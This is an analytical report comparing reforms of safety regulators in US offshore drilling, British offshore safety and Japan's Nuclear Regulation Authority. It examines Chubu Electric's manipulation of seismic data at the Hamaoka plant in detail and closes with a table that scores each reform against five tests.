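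Carrigan's contrast between politics and structure is the hardest part of his case to accept, because structure affects how well officials can resist political pressure. The commission made this point, and Carrigan allows that separating leasing from safety "can make a difference" if it protects officials from such pressure. BSEE offered little such protection, because its director had no fixed term and answered to the official in charge of leasing. The breakup addressed a real fault, but it did not go far enough to be a good test of what separation can do.

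Carrigan's work therefore gives the 2026 merger only limited support. It is a good reason to take coordination seriously, but his strongest evidence that competing mandates did little harm concerns revenue and safety, which the order did not recombine.

### Britain after Piper Alpha

Britain separated the functions more thoroughly. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The Department of Energy was then responsible for both developing Britain's oil and inspecting offshore safety. In 1990, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, recommended that responsibility for offshore safety move to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. The government transferred it in April 1991.

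BSEE had stayed in the same department as leasing, but Britain's offshore inspectors moved to HSE, which was outside the energy department and under a different minister. HSE also oversaw factories and building sites, so it had no particular stake in the growth of the oil industry. A 1974 Act had created HSE, and a 1992 Act brought offshore safety law into the same legal framework.

The separation has lasted 35 years, through governments of different parties and several reorganisations of the energy department. Since 2015 HSE has worked with that department's environmental regulator to oversee major accident hazards offshore, but HSE has kept responsibility for safety. The North Sea Transition Authority, a separate body, handles licensing and has a legal objective to maximise the economic recovery of oil and gas.

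It is hard to say how much the transfer itself improved safety, because Britain introduced the safety case at about the same time. The effects of the American break-up and the 2010 rules are hard to separate for the same reason. The British experience does weaken the argument that leasing and safety must share an agency to work together. It also suggests that a separation can survive strong political interest in oil, which British governments had too. HSE is still subject to political pressure, and ministers can restrict its budget. But the government needed an Act of Parliament, passed in 2013, to move nuclear safety from HSE to a new independent body.

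## How was Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority made independent?

Japan's Diet created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) by statute in June 2012, which Congress never did for the American offshore safety regulator. The NRA opened that September, replacing an agency inside the industry ministry. The government cannot easily remove the NRA's leaders, and the NRA can keep a reactor shut until it meets the latest standards. The law did less to settle where the NRA would find its experts, and foreign reviewers have criticised its staffing more than its legal position.

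### A commission with its own authority

The stated purpose of the Act that founded the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) is partly to end the problems that arise when one government body both promotes and regulates nuclear energy (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012). The NRA is an "Article 3 commission", a Japanese government body with a status similar to a ministry's. It sits under the Environment Ministry, but the Act gives the environment minister no part in its decisions. Its members exercise their authority independently and can issue their own regulations.

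The Act also required the government to consider within three years whether to move the regulator to the Cabinet Office (内閣府), at the centre of government. An official team saw no need to move it for the sake of independence, according to the Cabinet Office's record of the government's response to each recommendation of the Diet's Fukushima inquiry.

A chairman and four commissioners lead the NRA. The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both Houses of the Diet, and they may be reappointed. The first four commissioners had terms of two or three years so that the seats would not all become vacant at once. If the Diet is not sitting, the prime minister can fill a vacancy alone, but must dismiss the new member if the Diet does not consent in its next session.

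The prime minister must also dismiss a member who goes bankrupt, receives a prison sentence or takes a job with a nuclear company. Otherwise, the prime minister can remove a member only for incapacity, breach of duty or unbecoming conduct, and only after hearing the NRA's view and winning the consent of both Houses. The prime minister therefore cannot remove a member mid-term for voting to keep a reactor shut, a protection the director of the American offshore safety bureau lacked. Reappointment gives the government a weaker form of influence, since a member who wants a second term has some reason not to annoy the prime minister.

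The conflict-of-interest rules bar anyone who works for a nuclear operator or an industry association from being a member of the NRA. However, this bar covers only current jobs, and the Act has no cooling-off period. Members may not hold office in a political party, and they need the prime minister's permission for paid outside work. The NRA must publish its rules on research donations from nuclear companies.

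Two careers in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Profile of Commissioners* (2025) show what this permits. Shinya Nagasaki worked for a utility, Shikoku Electric, for less than two years around 1990. Tomoyuki Sugiyama was deputy head of the safety research centre at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a state research body that the NRA regulates, until he became a commissioner in September 2022. Neither career is good evidence of bias. Sugiyama had spent years studying severe accidents, and a country has few such specialists who have never worked for an organisation with a reactor.

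The NRA has no promotional duties, and it interprets its own role narrowly. In written answers, its secretariat (原子力規制庁, 2023) quoted a 2020 decision that the NRA's role is only to set standards, check facilities against them and inspect. On this view, how long the country should use a reactor is a policy question for others. This keeps the NRA well away from promotion, but it also lets the government change energy policy in ways that affect safety while the regulator declines to comment.

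The NRA's funding is less secure than its leadership, because it has no protected income and must negotiate its share of the national budget with the Ministry of Finance. The ministries that promote nuclear power have no say in its funding, and by early 2016 the NRA had always received what it asked for. The NRA's text of the Act as revised to June 2022 has the same rules on appointment, terms and dismissal as the original.

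### The no-return rule

To break the old regulator's career ties to the industry ministry, the Act bars the NRA's secretariat staff from transferring to any government body that promotes nuclear power. Staff who came from such a body have less reason to please their former colleagues because they cannot return.

The Diet's inquiry wanted this rule to apply from the first day, without exceptions. The Act instead allowed exceptions for five years on "unavoidable grounds", taking account of an official's motivation and ability. As the government prepared to open the new regulator, Sekine reported in the Asahi Shimbun article *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* that the rule would apply to only seven senior officials out of 485 staff. The figure came from unnamed sources, but it fits the wording of the exception, which was loose enough to cover almost anyone. The NRA did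 not specify which government bodies the rule covered until September 2015, and the exception lapsed two years later.

An early case shows how awkward the exception could be. In January 2013 a senior NRA official gave an electricity company a draft report on geological faults at its Tsuruga plant. UPI (2013) reported that the NRA reprimanded him and sent him back to the education ministry, where he had worked before. That ministry promotes nuclear research, so a rule without exceptions might have blocked the move.

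The rule also covers only people who leave for other parts of government. A separate clause restricts later jobs that would make the public doubt an official's fairness, but neither provision stops companies from lending staff to the NRA. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) reports that such secondments have risen significantly since 2012. CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, found people from regulated companies and their subcontractors in the NRA's licensing departments and regional offices. They are not allowed to do work related to their own employer or hold a post in which they could license it, and CNIC concedes that they are a small share of the NRA's 1,064 employees. Still, a seconded engineer expects to return to the industry, and so has the same incentive that the no-return rule removes for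 civil servants.

### Bringing the technical experts inside

The old regulator had relied on a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), for technical support. The Act ordered the government to abolish JNES and move its staff into the NRA, which happened in March 2014. The merger, new posts for reviewers and the recruitment of experienced engineers raised the NRA's authorised staff from 527 to 1,015, so the people who decide whether a reactor is safe had many more engineers working directly for them.

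Filling the posts took longer, and in the spring of 2016 the NRA had about 920 people for 968 posts. By March 2017 it had hired 185 people with experience in private companies and elsewhere, and 93 new recruits. The NRA needs people with industry experience for the same reason that the FAA delegates work to Boeing.

The NRA still relies partly on the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) and its safety research centre for research. In a December 2025 guide to its work for the NRA, JAEA acknowledges that the centre is not independent, because JAEA's management controls it and the NRA regulates JAEA. To limit the conflict of interest, JAEA separates its research for the NRA from its other activities, and a committee oversees this separation.

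### Open meetings

The Act requires the NRA to disclose its information thoroughly to guarantee "the public's right to know". The NRA holds its meetings in public as a rule and publishes records of discussions between its staff and the companies it regulates. The official in the Tsuruga case had handed over the report during a private "courtesy call", so the NRA barred staff from meeting plant operators alone, even for a courtesy visit (The Japan Times' *NRA to boost transparency after nuke industry contacts* (2013)). In 2018 it told reviewers to minimize private meetings before public review sessions. It then began transcribing meetings automatically and published 486 transcripts in the year to March 2020.

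Contacts with other ministries were a gap in this system. By December 2022, ten years after the NRA opened, questions had arisen about how its staff had prepared new rules for ageing reactors. The chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, told a press conference that month (原子力規制委員会, 2022) that he did not believe anyone had damaged the regulator's independence. But he asked staff to disclose their meetings with every government body covered by the no-return rule.

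Publishing transcripts makes it harder for officials to do favours in secret and lets outside experts read what a company told the regulator. However, the experts still cannot tell from a transcript whether the company's data are genuine.

### New standards for old reactors

The NRA's new standards for power reactors took effect in July 2013. They required stronger protection against natural hazards and made measures against severe accidents, such as a meltdown, a legal requirement for the first time. An amended reactor law also let the NRA apply new standards to existing reactors, a power known as backfitting that its predecessor had lacked. As a result, even reactors that had been licensed for decades had to pass a new review before they could restart.

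The review was a real barrier to restarting reactors. By the time the NRA's second chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, left office in September 2022, companies had applied for reviews of 27 reactors and had restarted ten, according to JAIF, an industry association. These figures don't separate delays caused by strict reviewers from those caused by poor applications.

The NRA can also press other parts of government. After repeated safety violations at Monju, a prototype fast reactor run by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the NRA recommended that the education ministry find another operator or fundamentally rethink the project. The ministry had no legal duty to agree, but according to the NRA's annual report, Monju then moved towards decommissioning.

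Backfitting allows for delay. Plants must have backup facilities for dealing with a terrorist attack or similar event, and operators had five years to complete them after the NRA approved the main plant's construction plan. In April 2026 the NRA agreed to start the five-year period when the reactor begins operation instead (Jiji Press, *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline*, 2026). In June the secretariat drafted the rule change for public comment (原子力規制庁, 2026). Under the draft, the period would run from the day the NRA confirms that the main plant is fit for use, and the change would also apply to a third backup supply of direct-current power.

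The change is defensible because a reactor that is shut down poses less danger than one that is running. But under the old rule, years spent on construction used up part of the grace period, whereas the new rule could let a reactor run for a full five years without the facility. In *劣化する原子力規制* ("Deteriorating Nuclear Regulation"), Mitsuta (2026), an opponent of nuclear power, counts the change among several recent concessions to operators. The NRA's power to order backfitting has not changed, but it is less effective if the deadline moves when companies struggle to meet it.

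### One restart review, step by step

A reactor needs several approvals before it can restart. The table follows the sequence in *新検査制度について* (Nishimura, 2021), an NRA official's presentation on the inspection system, and adds what each side contributes. The NRA can consider some steps in parallel.

| Step | What the operator supplies | What the NRA does |
|---|---|---|
| Basic design | An application to change the reactor's installation permit, with an analysis of natural hazards and severe accidents | Questions the analysis in review meetings and decides in public whether it meets the standards |
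| Detailed design | A construction plan showing how the equipment will meet the approved design | Checks the plan and approves it or asks for changes |
| Running the plant | An operational safety programme, including staff training | Reviews the programme and can require changes |
| Finished work | The completed plant and the records of the work | Inspects the plant and confirms that it is ready for use |
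| Operation | Its own periodic inspections and safety evaluations | Inspects the plant and the operator's safety work |

Suppose a utility calculates that the largest tsunami at its site would reach 12 metres and designs a wall to match. NRA specialists can first argue that an offshore fault is longer than the utility assumed and make it recalculate. They then check that the wall's design is strong enough, and inspectors can later examine the wall itself. But if the utility left a fault out of its original survey, the NRA could carry out every later check correctly and still approve a wall that is too low.

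The NRA therefore depends most on the operator at the first step, and falsified earthquake data at the Hamaoka plant later exposed this weakness. The NRA has its own seismologists and engineers, and can reject an analysis that looks wrong to them. They are much less likely to catch a false analysis that looks reasonable unless they examine the measurements behind it.

Mitsuta argues that they do not always do so. She cites a citizens' group that is suing to close old reactors and says the NRA did not look at the original data from test pieces used to monitor ageing in the reactor vessel at Takahama 1. The group has an interest in the case, and its allegation concerns a review of ageing rather than a restart, but the NRA could answer it by showing which data its reviewers examined.

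### Inspections before and after 2020

The NRA inherited an inspection system of separate checks, such as a pre-use inspection and a periodic equipment inspection. In January 2016 Philippe Jamet, a French nuclear regulator leading a foreign review team, said the rules did not let inspectors move freely around a plant or respond quickly to a problem (Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016)). An operator that knows what inspectors will check, and when, can prepare for them.

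The Diet changed the law in April 2017. After a trial that began in October 2018, the new inspection system came fully into force in April 2020. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRA now carries out a broader "nuclear regulatory inspection", with greater powers of access. Inspectors rate how serious each finding is, and the NRA uses an overall rating of the plant to decide how closely to inspect it afterwards.

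The same law gives operators clearer primary responsibility for safety and for improving it on their own initiative. This is sensible if inspectors test how well operators find their own faults, but closer to self-certification if they mostly read operators' reports, so much depends on the inspectors' skill. The NRA introduced formal inspector qualifications in 2017 and drew on the American inspector training programme.

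### What foreign regulators praised and criticised

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sent Jamet's team at the Japanese government's request. Nineteen regulators from 17 countries and five IAEA staff spent nearly two weeks with the NRA. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) praised how quickly Japan had created an independent and transparent regulator and written the lessons of Fukushima into law, including backfitting. The team also thought the NRA's openness and some of its decisions suggested it was independent in practice.

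The reviewers' main criticisms concerned competence. The NRA had itself concluded that it had too few qualified staff, especially for reviewing severe accidents and extreme natural events. Its managers changed jobs every two or three years, as is usual in the Japanese civil service, which makes it hard to build expertise. The skills it required of staff did not include judging a company's safety culture or the human causes of accidents, though the Diet's inquiry had blamed Fukushima largely on people and institutions. The reviewers also doubted that the NRA could attract and keep enough good people. The no-return rule may make that harder, because it closes off some posts that civil servants might otherwise hope for.

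Inspection had organisational problems as well as legal ones. The NRA outsourced some inspections to private bodies without checking their work well enough. It did not share findings with other authorities that inspected the same plants, and it could not tell how much time its staff spent inspecting reactors. The team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, including one to change the law so that inspections could be more effective.

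A follow-up mission in January 2020 judged that Japan had completed 10 of the recommendations and 12 of the suggestions, helped by the new inspection system. The IAEA called the progress significant but asked for further work on protecting workers from radiation and on transport safety. The NRA also had more to do on its management system. The new inspection system did not come fully into force until three months after the mission, so reviewers could examine the law, the training and the trial, but had no record of how inspectors would use their new powers when an operator resisted.

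Recruitment had improved by then but had not kept up with the NRA's growth. It had 1,008 staff for 1,056 posts in March 2020, and 1,013 for 1,074 the following January. In August 2024 a separate IAEA mission reviewed how Japan protects nuclear material and plants from theft and sabotage. Taguchi (田口, 2025), an NRA official, wrote that the regulator was strengthening its security work in response to that mission, and to the misuse of an ID card and a partial loss of security equipment at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

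## Has Japan's regulator withstood pressure, and can it check what operators tell it?

The NRA has several times kept reactors shut at great cost to their owners, which its predecessor could hardly have done. It has been less firm when the government wanted a new policy, or when nearly every operator was breaking the same rule. Its worst failure so far was in checking what an operator told it, and had little to do with pressure. For years Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant, gave the NRA earthquake data chosen to make the hazard look smaller. The NRA's reviewers accepted the result, and learned the truth from a whistleblower.

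### Three refusals

In April 2019 several utilities told the NRA that they would miss the deadline for their anti-terrorism facilities, and it refused to give them more time. Kyushu Electric shut one reactor at its Sendai plant in March 2020 and the other in May, and restarted them at the end of the year, after completing the work. Jiji Press reported that Kansai Electric's Mihama plant also had to stop for a time. The Sendai case is good evidence of independence because the reactors had been running normally, without an accident or scandal, and the missed deadline was the only reason for the shutdown.

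In April 2021, after the misuse of an ID card and the loss of security equipment at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the NRA banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel there, which made a restart impossible. The NRA lifted the ban in December 2023, after inspecting TEPCO's corrections. TEPCO badly wanted the plant's income to help pay for Fukushima, and the government wanted the electricity. But TEPCO was the easiest company in Japan to refuse after 2011, so the ban is weaker evidence that the NRA could withstand pressure from other operators.

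The third refusal, in November 2024, was the first time the NRA had rejected a reactor under its 2013 standards. Those standards forbid important reactor buildings above an active fault, and Japan Atomic Power could not rule out that one ran beneath its Tsuruga 2 reactor. The company had applied nine years earlier. The review stalled in 2020, when NRA reviewers noticed that the company had changed its descriptions of rock samples between versions of its documents. Japan Atomic Power may apply again, but it will need better evidence about the fault.

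The NRA hasn't relaxed the rule on active faults, and it ended the ban at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa without changing its security requirements. It has been less firm about the deadline that shut Sendai.

### A deadline most operators missed

The NRA had already moved that deadline once before it refused to extend it again in 2019. It first gave every plant until July 2018, then replaced that date with the five-year limit because its reviews were taking longer than expected.

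By February 2026, operators had still missed the deadline for installing anti-terrorism facilities at 11 of 12 reactors, according to The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026). Shinsuke Yamanaka, the NRA's chairman, said that a regulator should not enforce rules that nobody can follow however hard they try. He called the review an improvement and denied that it was deregulation. In August the NRA approved the change it had been preparing since the spring, so the five-year period now runs from the start of commercial operation.

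The new rule lets Onagawa 2, in northern Japan, keep running while its owner builds the facility. The reactor would otherwise have had to shut in December 2026. The deadline for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which restarted early in 2026, is expected to move from September 2029 to April 2031, according to Aliyeva's *Japan extends deadline for nuclear anti-terror facilities*.

Yamanaka has a point, since 11 failures out of 12 suggest that five years was too short, not just that one company was slow. But a company that missed the date could still comply with the old rule by stopping its reactor until the facility was ready, as Kyushu Electric did, and the loss of income gave it a reason to hurry. Under the new rule the reactor runs in the meantime, and people living nearby bear the risk of the delay. The NRA decided the other way in 2019, when the facts about construction were much the same. By 2026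 the government was pressing for restarts, and another reactor was months from a shutdown. Nobody has shown that this pressure changed the commissioners' minds, but the NRA gave up the rule that had best demonstrated its independence.

### Reactors older than 60

After Fukushima, Japanese law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. By 2022 the government was worried about fuel prices and emissions and wanted old reactors to run longer. In May 2023 the Diet passed a law that kept the 60-year limit but stopped counting time that a reactor spent shut for safety reviews, court orders and similar reasons. A reactor that spent ten years offline for a review could therefore run until 70 years after it opened. The law also took the limit out of the statute that the NRA administers. The industry minister now approves extensions, while the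 NRA assesses the condition of every reactor from its thirtieth year and at least every ten years after that.

The commissioners approved the NRA's part of this plan on 13 February 2023 by four votes to one, although they normally decide by consensus. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it. He argued that no new scientific or technical finding supported the change and that it did nothing to make reactors safer. He also objected that the longer the NRA spent on a strict review, the older the reactor would be when it closed. Tomoyuki Sugiyama voted in favour but complained that the commissioners had been working to a deadline set by others.

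Yamanaka argued that how long Japan uses its reactors is a policy question, as the NRA had decided in 2020, and that the new checks on old reactors would be stricter than the single review at 40 years. The second claim is plausible. Excluding time offline can also be defended on technical grounds, because a reactor vessel becomes brittle mainly through neutron bombardment, which stops when the reactor shuts down, but concrete and cables keep ageing. Ishiwatari's point about slow reviews also concerns safety, so the NRA could have answered it without going into energy policy.

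The secretariat's conduct before the vote is more troubling. Its staff met industry ministry officials seven times between July and September 2022, before the commissioners formally took up the subject in October. CNIC, a group critical of nuclear power, published documents about the meetings that December. The secretariat replied that its staff had only exchanged information with the ministry. A regulator does need to know about a bill that will rewrite its statute, but the NRA did not yet disclose such meetings, so outsiders had no published record against which to check the secretariat's reply.

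In July 2022, former industry ministry officials held the secretariat's three most senior posts for the first time, which added to the suspicion. Most of the experienced safety officials available in 2012 had worked under that ministry, so it isn't surprising that some led the secretariat a decade later. The NRA can also point to the no-return rule, but that rule can't remove old friendships or shared assumptions about what is reasonable to ask of a utility. The commissioners make the decisions, but they choose among options that the secretariat prepares.

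None of this proves that the ministry controlled the NRA. The dissent was public, and the NRA rejected Tsuruga 2 the following year. The NRA has shown that it will refuse a single company, but it has not openly resisted a national policy.

### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquakes

Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, is on the Pacific coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in the area where seismologists expect a great earthquake along the Nankai Trough, an offshore plate boundary. The company shut the plant in 2011 at the government's request, later built a 22-metre sea wall, and applied to restart reactor 4 in 2014 and reactor 3 in 2015. It expected a restart to save about 260 billion yen a year on power purchases, according to The Straits Times' *Japan regulator to pause review of Chubu Electric nuclear plant, seeks report*.

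Before restarting its plant, Chubu had to establish the "design basis ground motion", the strongest shaking that the plant must be built to withstand. A higher figure requires stronger supports for pipes and equipment, which adds expense and delays the restart. Engineers estimate the shaking by simulation. The same fault can rupture in many ways, so each simulation gives a different seismic wave. Chubu told the NRA that for each case it generated 20 waves under varying conditions and used the one closest to their average as the representative wave.

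The company actually used two other methods, which it described to the NRA in a report at the end of March 2026. In the first, it generated many sets of waves and picked the set it wanted, which it did at least 105 times between 2012 and fiscal 2021, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant*. In the second, it chose the representative wave first and then adjusted the other 19 so that this wave looked average. The company found at least three such cases, all in fiscal 2018. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that NRA inspectors later learned Chubu had asked a contractor to find favourable waves among more than 1,000, and in some cases nearly 30,000.

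An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a company runs nine simulations and describes the peak shaking in each with a single number: 600, 700, 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400. The average is 1,000. The company must show the regulator three waves and use the one closest to the average of those three.

| How the company picks three waves | Waves it shows | Their average | Representative wave |
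|---|---|---|---|
| One fair draw | 700, 1,000, 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Several draws, keeping the lowest | 700, 800, 1,000 | 833 | 800 |
| Choosing 700 first, then two waves around it | 600, 700, 800 | 700 | 700 |

A fair draw may not give exactly 1,000, but it is as likely to be too high as too low. The other two methods always lower the result. In the last row the company understates the shaking by 30 per cent, even though every wave is a genuine simulation and the representative wave is the closest to the average of the three.

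A larger pool of waves gives a company more room to select a low result. Suppose the waves follow a bell curve around 1,000 with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 200. The average of 20 waves drawn fairly will usually fall within about 90 of 1,000. If the company divides 1,000 waves into 50 sets of 20 and keeps the set with the lowest average, it can expect an average of about 900. With 30,000 waves, or 1,500 sets, it can expect about 850. The company can go lower still by choosing the representative wave first and then selecting others close to it. A pool of 1,000 would contain about 26 waves between 680 and 720, enough to fill a set of 20 in which a wave of 700 looks average.

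In this example, a reviewer could check all 20 waves, find nothing wrong with any of them and still accept a badly biased result. The figures are not Hamaoka's, and real waves vary in frequency and duration as well as strength.

### From approval to a suspected cover-up

The NRA broadly approved Hamaoka's design basis ground motion in September 2023 and its maximum tsunami estimate in October 2024, according to The Japan News (2026). Hamaoka's operator then hoped to finish the reviews of the plant's buildings and equipment, and of faults at the site, by the spring of 2026.

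In February 2025 someone outside the NRA told it about the earthquake data through the government's whistleblower protection system. The secretariat interviewed this person and began questioning Chubu in May. The company admitted the misconduct in December, and the NRA then suspended the review. Chubu made the matter public on 5 January 2026.

Yamanaka called it a "fabrication" and "a serious challenge to safety regulation". He said the review would have to start again, including the parts the NRA had already approved, or might end in rejection (AP, 2026). On 14 January the NRA ordered Chubu to report on the causes by the end of March. The commissioners also discussed refusing the restart and revoking the plant's installation permit. On 26 January inspectors entered Chubu's Nagoya headquarters to read documents and interview employees (The Japan News, *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe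 of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud*).

The inspectors reported on 1 July that Chubu had gathered and rewritten data after the NRA's questioning began in 2025, affecting 69 of the 225 sets under investigation. "We suspect there was a cover-up," Yamanaka said. The company had also kept almost no records of how it arrived at the ground motion, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). The NRA had therefore accepted one of the most important numbers in the application even though Chubu could not have documented how it was calculated.

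A committee of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu reported in September that at least 208 of the 225 assessments involved false explanations, concealment or other improper practices, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The committee had too few documents to decide on the other 17.

The known scale of the misconduct grew with each inquiry. In January the company described choices made around 2018, possibly earlier. In its March report, it traced the practice back to 2012 and identified at least 108 cases. The lawyers counted almost twice as many, although the two reports may have counted cases differently. If the NRA had accepted the company's first account, it would have missed most of the fraud a second time.

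### Why employees did it, and who objected

The committee did not link Chubu's president, Kingo Hayashi, or its chairman, Satoru Katsuno, directly to the manipulation. It found that senior managers had made an early restart a key business target and had harshly reprimanded the application team for slow progress. This may have pushed employees into wrongdoing, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

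Frustration with a slow review fits the timing only in part. An NRA official said that in 2018, when some of the cherry-picking occurred, the regulator was examining an active fault close to the plant (Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*). A high estimate would have been especially expensive then. But the practice began by 2012, before the NRA's new standards took effect and two years before the first application.

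Whistleblowers inside the company raised the falsification in 2019 and 2021, and senior management dismissed their concerns, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu's own report dates the first internal complaints to 2018. The NRA broadly approved the ground motion about five years later, without knowing about the complaints.

The journalist Takaaki Ishii (2026) blamed the regulator too, in a column for the Sankei newspaper. He pointed to a passage in the lawyers' report that he thought other newspapers had neglected. The NRA had asked Chubu to prepare for very large but unlikely ground motions, and people at the company considered this unrealistic. The lawyers criticised Chubu but accepted that one might reasonably weigh such demands against their benefit to society.

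The complaint raises a fair question about how much safety to require, and the NRA may have asked for too much. That doesn't excuse the company, which could have argued in the NRA's public review meetings that the scenario was too unlikely to matter. Other specialists could then have judged the argument. The complaint is also slight evidence of the NRA's independence, since captured regulators seldom irritate companies by demanding too much.

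### What the fraud cost Chubu

On 14 September Chubu announced that it would withdraw both applications and that Hayashi and Katsuno would resign. It submitted the withdrawal documents on 25 September, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart*. The NRA had spent months considering a formal refusal, but after the withdrawal it could no longer issue one. Hayashi said that the company would apply again once it had reformed itself.

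In late October Chubu Electric said it would book a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026)). That equals about a year and a half of the savings it had expected from a restart. On 6 November the industry ministry ordered the company to improve its operations. The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations* reported that the company had also falsified documents about decommissioning Hamaoka's two oldest reactors and overcharged customers for electricity.

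Chubu submitted its improvement plan on 26 November, promising to change its culture, strengthen compliance and improve internal channels for whistleblowers. According to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*, the company also wants an outside chairman and a new head for its nuclear division. It disciplined 13 people and asked two employees to resign.

Chubu's penalties were heavier for less senior managers. The company asked Katsuno, who was president when the misconduct occurred, to return half of six months' pay. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), it will have a former head of the nuclear civil engineering department return half of two years' salary. Hayashi lost his job but faced no further penalty, because investigators had not confirmed that he was directly involved. These penalties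 are consistent with the evidence about who chose the waves, but they are lenient towards the people who set the target and ignored the warnings.

The internal whistleblowing channel needs the most attention, since employees used the old one and managers dismissed their reports. A better office inside the company will help only if someone other than those managers sees the complaints. Chubu could send every complaint about safety data to the NRA as soon as it comes in. The plan went to the industry ministry, which promotes nuclear power, so the NRA will have to make its own demands if Chubu applies again.

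The NRA itself had not yet penalised the company at the start of December. Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reported on 1 December that the NRA's secretariat had placed the case at the most serious of four levels and that the authorities expected to impose a penalty by the end of the year.

### Would criminal penalties help?

Japan's reactor law had no criminal penalty for lying in an application for a safety review. In May 2026 the NRA decided to seek one, and it hopes the government will submit a bill to the Diet in 2027. Under the new law, the secretariat could file a criminal complaint when it found false statements, taking account of how malicious they were (Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026)). Japan's constitution forbids retroactive punishment, so the new offence could not apply to what Chubu has already done.

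The proposal is sensible mainly because of its effect on individuals. A utility that hopes to save 260 billion yen a year may not fear a fine, but an engineer told to find a lower wave might well fear prosecution and so have a good reason to refuse. Employees who have already taken part might hide the evidence more carefully, as somebody at Chubu apparently did even without the threat of prosecution. Promising leniency to those who come forward early would reduce that risk.

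But a penalty does little if the regulator rarely finds the offence. The misconduct at Chubu went on for at least a decade, and the NRA learned of it only because one person reported it.

### Could the reviewers have caught it?

The NRA acted independently at Hamaoka when it suspended a review on which a large utility had spent more than ten years, even though Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pushing for restarts. The plant stayed shut throughout the review, so it was not operating on the basis of false data. The broad approval in 2023 was only one stage of the review, and the NRA had not yet granted the permit.

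The NRA failed the third test, which was whether it checked facts itself. Later stages were unlikely to correct the mistake, because engineers would have designed the buildings and equipment to withstand the level of shaking that the NRA had already accepted.

At Tsuruga, the reviewers caught the altered descriptions of rock samples because they had an earlier version to compare. Chubu's deception was harder to detect, partly because the company did not show thousands of simulations it had run, and the 20 waves in a submission contained no obvious trace of them. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineering professor quoted by The Japan News, thought the subject was so specialised that even colleagues inside the utility may not have checked it properly.

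But reviewers could have detected the fraud. They could have asked for a complete log of every simulation, including those run by the contractor, and the near absence of records would itself have been a warning. They could have chosen the 20 waves themselves from the full pool. The NRA could also have run its own simulations for a sample of the 225 assessments. One result above Chubu's could be chance, but chance would be a very poor explanation if two dozen came out higher and hardly any lower.

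All of this takes time and specialist staff, and the NRA has had trouble recruiting. It could not rerun every calculation for every reactor, but it would not need to, because a company that doesn't know which calculations the NRA will repeat has reason to be careful with all of them.

Fifteen Japanese reactors had resumed operation by September 2026, after reviews that also relied on the operators' own analyses. The Hamaoka case makes the NRA's approval of those reactors less reassuring than it seemed, at least where nobody has checked the original simulations, though it is not evidence that their owners cheated. The NRA could choose a few of the restarted plants at random, obtain the contractors' files and repeat the selection of waves. If the results matched what the operators had submitted, the public would have a much better reason to trust the operators' analyses.

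## Which features made a reform effective or cosmetic?

Japan's reform did the most to change who could refuse a company and what consequences that person would face for refusing. The break-up of the American offshore regulator did the least, though the drilling rules of the same years made a real difference. None of the reforms gave a regulator a reliable way to catch a company that hid data or reported it selectively. The best evidence on that problem comes from outside the three industries, from a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in India and an American board's inspections of accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

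### The five tests applied

The verdicts in this table are judgements about how each reform has worked in practice as well as about its legal text.

| Test | US aviation (2020 Act) | US offshore drilling (2010–11 break-up and rules) | Japan's nuclear regulator (2012 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it refuse or stop an activity? | Passes, as it did before | Passes, as it did before | Passes, with a new power over old reactors |
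| Is it free of promotional duties? | Mostly; Congress repealed targets for speed and delegation | Partly; revenue moved out, but leasing and safety shared a superior | Passes |
| Can it check facts itself? | Partly; more disclosure, but weak factory audits | Partly; inspectors watch key tests, but an industry body shaped the outside audits | Partly; it has its own experts, but they missed the Hamaoka fraud |
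| Does it have protected staff and money? | Fails for unit members, whose employer sets their pay | Fails; no fixed term for the director and no protected income | Passes for commissioners, fails on money |
| Is it hard to abolish or weaken? | Partly; a statute, which Congress relaxed within two years | Fails; one order reversed another | Mostly; a statute, though the Diet took the reactor age limit out of the NRA's hands |

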